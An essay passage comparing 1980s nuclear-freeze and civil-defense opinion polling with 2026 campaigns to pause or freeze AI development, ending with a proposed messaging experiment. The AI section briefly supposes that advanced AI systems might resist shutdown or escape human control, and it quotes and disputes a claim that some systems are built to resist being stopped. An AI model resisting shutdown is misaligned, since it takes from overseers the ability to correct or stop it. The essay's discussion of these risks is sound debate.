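People were pessimistic about survival but thought protection would help. Nehnevajsa asked them to rate the survival chances of people in their area on a scale from "very good" to "very bad", and turned the answers into an index from 0 to 100. For a war "next week", with only existing protection, the index was 27. It rose to 42 with fallout shelters, 50 with blast shelters, 54 with evacuation, and 58 with evacuation to fallout shelters.

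The index of 27 means that the average respondent thought the chances of survival were bad, since it would have been 25 if everyone had chosen the answer one step above "very bad". Nehnevajsa treated it as a forecast that 27 percent of Americans would survive, and calculated the number of survivors (66,582,000), although no respondent had given him a percentage. Still, the index roughly doubled with evacuation and shelter, and FEMA also claimed that evacuation would double survival, from 40 percent to 80. The public seems to have accepted something like FEMA's ratio but started from a more pessimistic estimate of survival.

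Eighty percent of respondents rejected the argument that civil defense programs make no sense because they would not save enough people, and 76 percent agreed that such programs could save many lives in a nuclear war. About 63 percent thought survivors could rebuild the country. Yet 87 percent said nobody could win a nuclear war, and more than a third thought life after one would not be worth living.

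These answers are compatible, because people can doubt their own chances of survival but believe a program might save others. A woman in Chicago could expect to die in the first hour and still want an evacuation plan, or a stocked shelter in the Iowa town where her sister lives. So even if the physicians destroyed her belief that she could protect herself, she might still have supported civil defense.

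About 77 percent of respondents to the 1978 survey lived in places that the Defense Department classed as high-risk. They were more pessimistic than other respondents about surviving a war that came without warning, but they found crisis relocation slightly more desirable, apparently because they were in greater danger.

Respondents in richer counties rated their chances of surviving in shelters lower than respondents in poorer counties did, and they were less inclined to evacuate. If PSR and the freeze campaign recruited mainly in richer counties, their organizers would have met a higher proportion of civil defense skeptics than there was in a national survey. Nehnevajsa warned, though, that a difference between counties need not hold between rich and poor individuals.

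### How far to trust the surveys

FEMA paid for both reports and reviewed the second before publication. The 1987 summary attributes the arguments against civil defense to "a small but vocal group" and states that the findings generally contradict them. A sponsor like this is more likely to influence the choice of questions than the answers, and support depended on the question. About 34 percent of respondents supported spending more than the then-current 56 cents per person on "preparedness programs", but 67 percent supported spending more on "protecting people from nuclear war".

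The 80 percent figure has a similar weakness. The statement people rejected did not mention nuclear war, and when Nehnevajsa asked what "civil defense" meant to them, only 2 percent said protection against attack. Many may have been thinking of tornadoes. But the statement that 76 percent accepted did mention nuclear war, so this cannot fully explain the results. The well-known tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out cannot fully explain them either, because the 80 percent had to disagree.

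The switch from personal interviews to the telephone makes the trend harder to read. In 1978 respondents chose from a card that included "undecided, depends". In 1987 interviewers recorded that answer only if people volunteered it. The undecided share on evacuation plans fell from 10.0 to 2.3 percent, and opposition more than doubled, from 8.2 to 17.7 percent. Most of that increase probably came from people who would have picked the middle answer if someone had shown it to them.

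The worst problem with these figures is the nine-year gap. Support for civil defense could have dropped by fifteen points in 1982 and recovered by 1987, and the figures would not show it. In 1982 FEMA's spokesman, James Holton, complained to Zuckerman of "almost blind revulsion" toward anything to do with nuclear war. Nehnevajsa had planned a national survey for early 1983, close to the height of the freeze campaign, but his 1987 table of trends has no figures between 1978 and 1987. FEMA also commissioned Gallup's *Attitudes toward the civil defense program* (1982), a three-volume survey from the year when a dip would have been most likely.

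*Public mood*, a 1984 *Foreign Affairs* article by Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble, reports that Americans thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. Independent polls with findings like this don't contradict Nehnevajsa, because they were about what a war would do, and his respondents were almost as gloomy about that. No independent poll from these years is known to have asked whether civil defense was worth having and found that most people said no.

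### Pessimism that grew for thirty years

The share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in 1983. This is the only large change in nuclear beliefs that Fiske found in four decades of surveys, and it appears to favor the physicians.

The rise in pessimism was too gradual to be mainly the physicians' work. Fiske describes it as steady, and thirty points over about thirty years is about a point a year. At that rate, only about five points of the increase would have come between 1978, when Helen Caldicott began reviving PSR, and 1983. Even if PSR caused all five, most of the pessimists had reached their view without its help.

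The weapons themselves are a more obvious cause. When Gallup asked in 1951 how safe people would feel in their own community in an atomic war, 42 percent said safe and half said unsafe. In larger cities 56 percent said unsafe, compared with 44 percent in rural areas. The Soviet Union then had only a few atomic bombs and would have had to deliver them by airplane. According to Fiske, 68 percent of Americans in the early 1950s expected the military to protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. By 1983 the Soviet Union had thousands of hydrogen bombs on missiles that could arrive in half an hour.

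The timing also fits poorly with the redirection claim, that people who lose hope of surviving turn to politics. If that were so, the antinuclear movement should have grown along with pessimism through the 1960s and 1970s, but it nearly disappeared after the 1963 test ban and stayed weak for fifteen years. Losing hope was evidently not enough to make people join, though it may have made them easier to recruit once something else prompted them to act.

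### A freeze most people already wanted

Polls in the early 1980s found that about 77 percent of Americans favored a mutual nuclear freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. Fiske cites research showing that support for the idea had held firm since 1945. If so, neither the physicians nor the freeze campaign had to win over a majority, and the physicians' claim that no protection was possible cannot explain opinions that most people already held.

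The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* (1983), for which Gallup interviewed 1,547 adults in late October and November 1982, found that the public's views on foreign policy were basically stable. It also found that leaders in business, the universities and the press were closer to the public than to the Reagan administration on arms control. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported that 60 percent of evangelical Christians favored a verifiable freeze and 18 percent opposed it, even though the best-known evangelical preachers attacked the freeze.

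This support had limits. Only 35 percent of Nehnevajsa's respondents in 1987 wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviets did. In a Time survey just after the freeze's victories at the polls in November 1982, 39 percent of Americans agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. The share who thought the defense budget could safely be cut had fallen from 66 to 56 percent since October.

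People also did not treat protection and prevention as alternatives. In 1987, 80 percent favored an agreement to reduce nuclear weapons to equal levels, and 76 percent thought civil defense could save many lives. Both groups are so large that they must overlap. At least

76 + 80 − 100 = 56 percent

of respondents held both views, assuming that the few who skipped the second part of the interview were like the rest. More than half the public, then, supported arms control without having given up on civil defense. Asked directly, 58 percent denied that a Soviet-American halt in producing nuclear weapons would make civil defense less necessary, while 38 percent agreed. And 84 percent rejected the argument, which some physicians made, that civil defense raises the chance of war by making the Soviets think an attack is coming.

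### Marches, ballots and members

On June 12, 1982, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. It was the largest peace rally the country had seen. That year the campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the UN.

The freeze then went on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. It passed in every state but Arizona (Wisconsin in September and the other eight in November) and in all but three of the localities. About 60 percent of the people who voted on it said yes, well below the 77 percent support it had in the polls. In California, where Reagan had campaigned against it in person, it got 52 percent. Evidently a popular President could persuade some of the people who had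 supported the freeze in polls to change their minds.

Congress moved more slowly than the public. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes. It passed a nonbinding one in May 1983, 278 to 149, but later that month voted to release money for the MX, a large new missile. The Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 that October to set the freeze aside. In 1984 the Democrats included the freeze in their platform and lost 49 states to Reagan.

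By November 1983 more than 370 city councils and 71 county councils had endorsed the freeze. By June 1982 FEMA had counted only 39 local governments opposed to crisis relocation. These counts are more than a year apart, and refusing a federal program takes more trouble than passing a resolution. Even so, unlike Cambridge, most of the councils that endorsed the freeze seem not to have taken a stand against evacuation first.

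PSR grew quickly too, though the figures conflict. *Physicians for Social Responsibility*, an encyclopedia article, reports that 500 people joined after the group placed an advertisement in a medical journal that happened to appear the day after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. It also reports that membership jumped from 300 to 5,000 within two weeks. Over the next five years PSR recruited 23,000 doctors, roughly one in twenty in the country, and set up about 150 chapters. D Magazine puts membership at more than 30,000 doctors and medical students, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) puts it at 55,000 in the mid-1980s. The totals may differ partly because the sources cover different years and count different kinds of members.

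A reactor accident set off PSR's first burst of growth, two years before Reagan took office and three before FEMA announced its $4.2 billion plan. By 1990, with the Cold War ending, membership had dropped to 40,000. Hospitals could treat no more burn victims in 1990 than in 1985, so members should have stayed if the no-medical-response message had been enough to keep them in the movement.

These large numbers still came from a small part of the public. The country had about 168 million adults in 1982. If 77 percent of them favored a freeze, fewer than 2 percent of those supporters signed the petitions that went to the UN. Fiske's review found that most people told pollsters they approved but did not write letters, join groups, give money or sign anything.

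### Why the campaign grew when it did

Opinion was fairly stable, so any explanation of the surge has to account for why people *acted* in 1982 but not in 1977. At least four causes other than the physicians' message could explain this, and they probably reinforced one another.

On the day Reagan was elected in November 1980, the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns where Randy Kehler, Frances Crowe and other activists had put it on the ballot. In March 1982, about 88 percent of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered the freeze voted for it. That April, a group called Ground Zero ran a week of events across the country on the effects of a nuclear attack. The campaign gave people something easy to do close to home, which may be why it turned an old opinion into votes, although earlier peace groups had also organized hard, with much less success.

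The administration's talk of limited and winnable nuclear war explains the timing better. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, found that Americans' expectations of a nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were falling by late 1983. The freeze campaign held its largest rally and won most of its ballot victories in 1982. Reagan's officials treated the freeze as a response to their policies. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said they saw it as a "serious partisan political threat" that could affect the 1984 election.

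Powell's trend is also hard to reconcile with redirection. In November 1983, *The Day After* spread pessimism about survival to far more people than any lecture tour could reach. If despair about protection drove people to protest, the freeze campaign should have grown in 1984, but it shrank. People may need to think war is near before they act, even if they are sure they would not survive it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* reported that by early 1985 the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's chief concern had risen from 17 to 26 percent, while the share naming unemployment had fallen from 46 to 24 percent. One of the people presenting the results thought that worrying about being vaporized depended on "whether your stomach is full or empty." As fewer people named unemployment, other concerns had to gain share, so the rise is weak evidence that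 people were more afraid of nuclear war. It does show that the public can rank nuclear war higher while the movement against it declines.

The new missiles mattered most in Europe, where NATO was about to base them. In the fall of 1983, about five million people around the world joined antinuclear demonstrations, many of them in countries due to receive the missiles. For Americans, the missiles were part of a larger buildup, and the freeze campaign had peaked before the first missiles reached Europe.

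The churches helped the campaign reach people who would never have joined a peace group. The National Council of Churches, the United Methodists, the Episcopalians and the Synagogue Council of America all endorsed it, as did the American Nurses Association and the main teachers' union. A Methodist who ignored Caldicott might listen to her own minister. Religious support better explains how the campaign spread than why it started when it did, because churches had preached against nuclear war for decades.

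The physicians' message probably contributed alongside these causes. It gave speakers a vivid, respectable reason to call nuclear war unacceptable, and doctors were hard to dismiss as radicals. PSR would therefore have been useful to the freeze movement even if none of its listeners had ever believed that fallout shelters would protect them.

### Could redirection have happened unnoticed?

National polls could have missed a redirected minority, just as the surveys on *The Day After* could have missed new recruits. Suppose that 5 percent of American adults lost hope of surviving a nuclear war between 1978 and 1983, as the steady trend implies, and that one in ten of them took up antinuclear politics as a result. That comes to

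168 million × 0.05 × 0.10 = 840,000 people,

nearly as many as marched in New York. In a survey of 1,600 adults they would be about eight respondents. The physicians could have redirected enough people to fill Central Park without moving any of Nehnevajsa's percentages by a full point.

The totals also don't show who changed. Nehnevajsa asked the same people about survival, civil defense and arms control, but his 1987 report gives results only for the sample as a whole. Anyone with the original data could check whether respondents who rated survival lowest supported arms control more strongly than the rest. If they did not, that would be strong evidence against the redirection claim. Even if they did, their political views might have made them pessimistic about survival, as may have happened with the activists whom Tyler and McGraw studied.

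So the polls are strong evidence against the claim that the country as a whole gave up on shelters and turned to the freeze instead, but they don't rule out that some thousands of committed people did.

### The missile shield as a rival promise

Reagan announced his missile shield on March 23, 1983, and hoped it would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was meant to end the vulnerability that the physicians had described. Citizens would have to pay taxes for it, but they would not have to dig trenches or sign petitions. It therefore looks like a plan designed for people who felt helpless, which would fit Boyer's view that it undercut the freeze.

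Graham (1986), in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense*, collected 74 national polls on missile defense and similar ideas from 1945 to 1985 and found that as many as two-thirds of Americans had always thought a defense against nuclear weapons was possible. The atomic scientists' campaign to convince Americans that no defense existed evidently did not persuade most of them. In June 1946, during the campaign, 54 percent expected the United States to work out a defense before other nations could use the bomb against it, and two months later 56 percent did. In early 1947, 61 percent told a different pollster that scientists would find a defensive weapon.

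An exception in Graham's collection shows how much the answers depended on wording. In December 1945, only 11 percent of respondents said there was a real defense when the question began by citing an Air Force general and "many scientists" who saw none.

But a sense of helplessness probably doesn't explain support for SDI. Graham found that about three-quarters of Americans believed, wrongly, that the country already had a fairly effective defense against nuclear weapons. People who believed this would not have supported SDI out of despair at being undefended. Their belief is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent who rated their own chances as poor, unless many of them counted the threat of retaliation as a defense or had never considered the two beliefs together.

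Support for SDI varied widely with the wording of the question. Up to 75 percent approved when questions stressed defense in general, but majorities were opposed when questions mentioned cost or nuclear weapons. About 70 percent of people had heard of the plan, but no more than a quarter followed the debate closely, so many of the answers were probably first reactions to the question.

An earlier debate over missile defense suggests that highly educated people are more easily persuaded than the general public when experts say a defense will not work. In 1969 more Americans favored than opposed a proposed antimissile system. That spring and summer, scientists argued that it would fail, and people with more than a college education turned against it. The general public turned against it only in 1971, because of the expense. If opinion on civil defense worked the same way, PSR's technical case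 would have persuaded other professionals far more than it persuaded the general public, which fits both the group's growth and Nehnevajsa's flat percentages.

SDI also did not stop the freeze at once. The House had rejected the idea the year before, but six weeks after Reagan's speech it passed its freeze resolution by a much wider margin. When Nehnevajsa asked people in 1987 whether arms control or SDI would do more for national security, 62 percent chose arms control and 29 percent chose SDI. Civil defense and SDI came out almost even, at 45 percent to 44.

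Many Americans may have seen Star Wars and a treaty as compatible. Graham found that the public wanted to negotiate limits on Star Wars and also believed that going ahead with it would get the Soviets to negotiate. A person with that view could support Reagan's plan in 1983 for the same reason she had voted for the freeze in 1982.

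## What the episode suggests for messages about AI risk

In 2026 several American groups started campaigning for a freeze on AI development, with the nuclear freeze as their model. Doctors, including some from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), had already compared the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. The nuclear freeze has useful lessons for AI campaigns, mostly about how to word a demand. It gives much less support to the idea that people will act on AI if told they cannot protect themselves.

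### The freeze as a model

Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, argues that people who want to stop companies from "racing to replace us with machines" should study how the freeze campaign worked. He credits Randall Forsberg with a simple, ambitious and bilateral demand. He also admires the campaign's broad coalition, in which retired admirals worked alongside Hollywood celebrities. In 1980, the freeze won 59 percent of the vote in Massachusetts districts that Reagan carried.

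Polls support Lovely on the value of a bilateral demand, since far more Americans favored a mutual freeze than wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons on its own. AI campaigns differ on whether to make such a demand. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge promoted by popular video creators, asks for international agreements. Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded in 2026, wants federal legislation. If opinion about AI resembles opinion about nuclear weapons, a law that left Chinese developers free to continue could lose much of its support once opponents pointed this out. But Americans can't vote in China, so a federal law may be easier for them to win.

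A freeze is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. Forsberg's proposal covered missiles, bombers and test explosions, most of which governments could count or detect. "AI development" could mean training larger models, improving the software around them or finding new uses for old ones, and a government that stopped the training of larger models might do nothing about the other two.

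Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a web page for a protest on October 20, 2026, gives the nuclear freeze more credit than it earned. The organizers write that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." But no freeze took effect, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva missile talks seventeen months after the march. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union and the freeze campaign had shrunk.

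About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office during the walkout, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), and others rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses. If 50 rallies each drew two dozen people, about 1,200 took part, or roughly one for every 800 who marched in 1982. The comparison is harsh because Irreplaceable had launched only in August, and Forsberg's proposal also drew little notice in its first seven months.

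Critics on the right and the left think the nuclear freeze is a bad example to follow. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, revives the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of it as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." Popular demands can be bad policy. Opponents of the freeze argued that it would block safer replacements for old weapons, and a badly drafted AI freeze might also stop developers from fixing dangerous models.

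The freeze proposal asked two governments to stop doing specific things, so a writer in CounterPunch was wrong to complain, from the left, that it "made no demands on power" and resembled a giant coffee morning. The complaint is fairer about enforcement, since members of Congress could vote for a nonbinding freeze and then release money for the MX missile in the same month. Some AI groups want to make it riskier for politicians to refuse their demands. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules.

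### Doctors who warn about AI

In May 2023 a group of doctors and public health experts, some of them from IPPNW, wrote in *BMJ Global Health* that AI threatened humanity much as nuclear weapons had in the 1980s. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) reported that they wanted AI restricted until governments could regulate it properly. BMJ Group (2023) reported that they wanted health professionals to raise the alarm, but also wanted stronger public institutions and effective checks on the companies and armed forces developing AI.

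*Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), by a British doctor, makes the fullest comparison with the antinuclear physicians. It proposes a coalition of health workers, modeled on IPPNW, to address artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or exceed human thinking in many fields. Members would document AI's effects on health as rigorously as IPPNW documented those of nuclear weapons, and explain technical risks in terms that politicians and the public understand. Armitage expects people to listen because they trust doctors, and he thinks medical networks could help countries cooperate.

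Armitage's case is good for the parts of the problem that doctors know about. They can study how unemployment affects health, how false medical advice spreads, and whether hospitals are ready for an engineered epidemic. But they have no special knowledge of whether developers can keep control of a very capable system. The physicians of the 1980s faced a similar limit, since counting burn beds did not qualify them to judge missile treaties. But they were experts on the harm itself, whereas the worst harm on his list, human extinction, depends mostly on questions in computer science.

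Doctors who speak outside their field also make mistakes that critics can use against them, as Helen Caldicott did. Armitage wrote in September 2025 that existing AI systems could not transfer knowledge from one field to another. By then a single chatbot could pass medical exams, write software and solve mathematics problems.

Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, also mentions existential risk but wants the health community to contribute to AI's development and governance. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has medical uses, such as reading scans. "Prevention" therefore cannot mean the same thing for AI as it did for nuclear war, and anyone who uses the word has to say which systems they want to prevent.

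IPPNW does not seem to have carried its own message over to AI. After its October 2025 congress in Nagasaki, members repeated in Common Dreams' *From Nagasaki, a Prescription for Survival* (2025) that "Prevention is the only cure" for nuclear war. IPPNW also set up a working group on AI at the congress, but its main demand is only that the nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of the systems that command their weapons.

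### What AI messages give people to do

Some advice about AI tells people how to protect themselves. The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word, so that a father can check whether a panicked caller is his daughter or a clone of her voice. Teachers tell students to verify what chatbots write. Like the advice to stay indoors after a nuclear explosion, this advice takes little effort to follow and probably helps.

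Retraining is the closest parallel to crisis relocation. A bookkeeper who fears automation may well be able to finish a course in another occupation, but whether it protects her income depends on which jobs AI takes over next and how many other people take the same course. She controls neither, just as a family on the road to Dannemora could not control when the President ordered the evacuation.

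Other writers deny that any protection would work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everybody if anyone built it with methods like today's. They conclude that governments have to stop everyone from building one. Armitage is more cautious, writing that once misaligned systems (ones whose goals conflict with human values) are autonomous enough, reversing their behavior "would likely be unachievable". This is close to the physicians' argument that doctors must prevent what they cannot treat.

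Many campaigns instead concentrate on what people should demand together:

- The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe. More than 700 public figures and others signed it, according to *Pause Advocacy*, a wiki article.
- Team Human asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.
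- Irreplaceable demands "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". In Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, the group sets out yearly steps toward binding federal rules by January 1, 2030.
- Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) is a petition with a target of one million signatures. It asks governments and companies to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships".
- The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called in November 2026 for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

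Some of these demands are easier to check than others. IPPNW's is the clearest, because it names nine governments and one thing they must not do, though outsiders would struggle to verify compliance. Guterres and Irreplaceable set deadlines, but the contents of the framework and the federal rules are still undecided. A government could claim to have met Ekō's demand by passing almost any law on AI.

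Ekō also tells readers that some powerful systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". Armitage, like most researchers who worry about this, says a system might develop resistance to shutdown against its makers' wishes. Ekō's claim is much harder to defend, though it presents a more compelling villain.

Several groups try to raise collective efficacy directly. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), a workshop at MIT, began its invitation by saying that many people feel "discouraged or powerless", then promised that people who act together have the power to bring AI under public control. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, offers a little evidence that the number of supporters matters. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. This is one politician's explanation for not acting, and politicians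 do not always act when they have public support.

### What studies of AI messages have measured

No known published experiment has used messages about AI risk to vary people's sense of personal or collective efficacy, though one may exist, since researchers publish on AI so quickly. The closest studies cover parts of the question.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports randomized studies of whether a warning can help people resist persuasion by a chatbot. People first gave their opinion on a topic and reported their general trust in AI. Some then read a general warning, and others read nothing. In the second study, a third group also learned the specific motives of the chatbot they were about to meet. Everyone then exchanged at least three messages with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and answered the questions again.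 The warning helped protect people, so it would be false to say that individuals can do nothing about manipulative AI. Researchers could easily extend this design by asking whether the warning made people less interested in regulating persuasive chatbots.

*Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory to checking what chatbots write. The model includes the usual beliefs about threat and efficacy, as well as "maladaptive rewards", the benefits of not checking, such as finishing an essay sooner. The study measures whether students intend to check. Research on *The Day After* showed that people can intend to do much more than they actually do, and we can learn little about politics from a private act like checking a reference.

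*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Before and after the talk, people were asked how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were, and how high a priority it should be. The study also compared people who already knew the subject with people who didn't. Its design resembles that of the studies of *The Day After* and has similar weaknesses. The audience chose to come, and a change in perceived risk does not show whether anyone felt able to reduce that risk.

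In a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, analyzed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced systems, and so were people who trusted the government more. But in Alan Marsh's 1977 study, the people most ready to protest had low trust in government. If both findings hold for AI, many of the people who tell pollsters they want regulation may not be the ones who would march for it.

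Pollsters usually ask about AI's risks or about people's control over it in their own lives. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 55 percent of American adults wanted more of that control. But the redirection claim depends on people believing that citizens can change what governments and companies do, which is different from wanting more control in their own lives.

### A warning needs a demand

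Anyone who tells people that they cannot protect themselves from AI should also tell them what to ask for and why they might get it. Otherwise the warning may only make people fatalistic, as the physicians' message could have. Fear can also lead people to the wrong remedy. Just as Americans supported the hydrogen bomb in 1950, people who fear AI may decide that their own country should build the most powerful system first. The campaign against fallout before the 1963 test ban is a better precedent, because campaigners asked for one specific thing that two governments could agree to.

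There are good reasons to doubt this advice. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The demand was specific, simple and limited in time, and the developers ignored it, according to *Pause Advocacy*. Winning can also weaken a movement. The antinuclear movement nearly disappeared after the 1963 treaty, while the arsenals kept growing. An AI campaign that won a weak law might lose its members in the same way.

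The psychological evidence is also mixed, because the antinuclear studies did not consistently link people's sense of efficacy to what they intended or did. The case for adding a demand therefore rests partly on the common-sense point that people who want to help need to know what to do.

The demand may also require people to give something up. Cambridge voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons work that might have eliminated some of their jobs. Many people now use AI at work or for advice, and some of them would not support a freeze that took away tools they liked. A freeze on *more capable* systems would take less from them today, though they would still give up whatever those systems might have done for them.

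Telling people that they can't protect themselves probably matters less in messages about extinction than in messages about unemployment. FEMA had made a promise that the physicians could contradict, but no government tells families how to survive a superintelligence. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 readers think retraining would protect their income, and 50 think they could protect themselves from an AI that had escaped human control. Redirection could then move at most 400 people on jobs and 50 on extinction. The other 950 already don't expect to protect themselves from such an AI. They might doubt the danger or think that nobody can stop it, and telling them that a bunker is useless addresses neither view.

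### Where "no response is possible" holds

Writers should claim that no response is possible only when they believe it about the specific danger they are describing. Some physicians took a claim that was right about a large nuclear war and applied it to a single small bomb, and people who warn about AI can make the same mistake. Armitage's list of dangers ranges from tampering with medical records to human extinction. A hospital can keep offline copies of its records and practice working on paper, and a household with three days of water is better prepared for a cyberattack on the water supply. These preparations would not help against a superintelligence that set out to kill everyone.

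Yudkowsky and Soares, to their credit, limit their claim to one kind of system, but they are far more certain about it than most others who share their worry. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic whom Irreplaceable quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. A campaign that quotes Hubinger is warning about a serious risk and should not present his estimate as a forecast that everyone will die.

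One objection is that nobody can draw the boundary between treatable and untreatable AI dangers very well. The physicians could divide the number of injured by the number of hospital beds, and FEMA could measure how much radiation a basement blocks. Nobody can do a similar calculation for losing control of an AI, and people might be able to shut down a weak system that misbehaved but not a stronger one a year later. Campaigners may also fear that a careful list of treatable dangers will make the untreatable one sound less urgent. It might, but if people find out that a warning was false about scams or power cuts, they have a reason to disbelieve it about superintelligence.

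### People can prepare and still want prevention

Campaigners don't need to talk people out of preparing. In 1987, more than half of Americans supported both arms control and civil defense. A worker can likewise take a course and sign a petition, and may be more willing to trust campaigners who don't sneer at the course.

The case against this is that holding an attitude takes little effort, while time and money are limited. People who spend two evenings a week in a classroom can't spend those evenings at meetings. Companies may also offer tips and training as a substitute for rules, much as PSR feared that hospital plans would make nuclear war look manageable. As with those plans, a precaution that would save very few people does net harm if the complacency it causes makes a catastrophe even slightly more likely. This is a serious objection to selling bunkers as an answer to superintelligence,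 but a weak one to a family code word, which stops some frauds and is unlikely to make anyone complacent about extinction.

### An experiment on AI and jobs

Researchers could test the redirection claim more easily on AI than on nuclear war, because they can choose a danger that many people still expect to protect themselves against. Job loss is a good candidate. They would recruit workers who think retraining would probably protect their income and a comparison group who don't, then randomly give each person one of six short articles about AI and employment.

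All six articles would describe the same threat. Two would leave out retraining, two would present accurate evidence that it often fails, and two accurate evidence that it can work. Randomized trials provide both kinds of evidence, since some courses aimed at particular industries have raised earnings while large public programs have often done little. One article in each pair would also name a bill, explain what it would do and give honest reasons to think it could pass. Every reader would get the same link for writing to their representative, so only the reasons for using it would differ.

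The researchers would measure:

- whether people's faith in retraining changed, since otherwise the experiment has not tested the claim
- whether they thought citizens could influence AI policy, and whether a group like theirs could win
- whether they wrote to their representative within two weeks, as recorded through the link
- whether they gave part of their payment to a campaign, or enrolled in a course
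- whether they wanted the country to build AI faster, which would be the equivalent of supporting the hydrogen bomb
- whether they were still doing anything after three months

If the redirection claim is right, the discouraging articles will produce more letters than the ones that leave out retraining, mainly from workers who had counted on it. If workers who never believed in retraining respond just as strongly, the cause is something else, perhaps anger. If the discouraging articles reduce letters unless they also name the bill, messages that deny protection are risky without a demand. The encouraging articles test whether promoting preparation makes people less likely to write. If they produce as many letters as the articles that leave out retraining, campaigners can recommend courses without losing support.

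The experiment would need about 7,500 of the hopeful workers, or 1,250 for each article, if 10 percent of people normally write and only the combination of discouragement and a named bill raises this to 15 percent. If 40 percent of workers have some faith in retraining, researchers would have to screen nearly 19,000 to find enough. A second experiment could replace job loss with a loss of control over AI, and vary whether the article says that nobody could reverse it. Few people would start with any faith in personal protection, so this would test Yudkowsky and Soares's kind of warning rather than redirection.

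Even 7,500 people are too few to show whether a message recruits the small minority on whom movements depend. Campaigns could test this by randomly showing visitors different versions of their web pages. If one visitor in a thousand normally volunteers, detecting a rise to 1.2 in a thousand takes about 430,000 visitors for each version. Team Human, whose creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, might get that many. Its visitors would mostly be people who already liked the creators or worried about AI, so the version that recruited more of them might still fail with everyone else.
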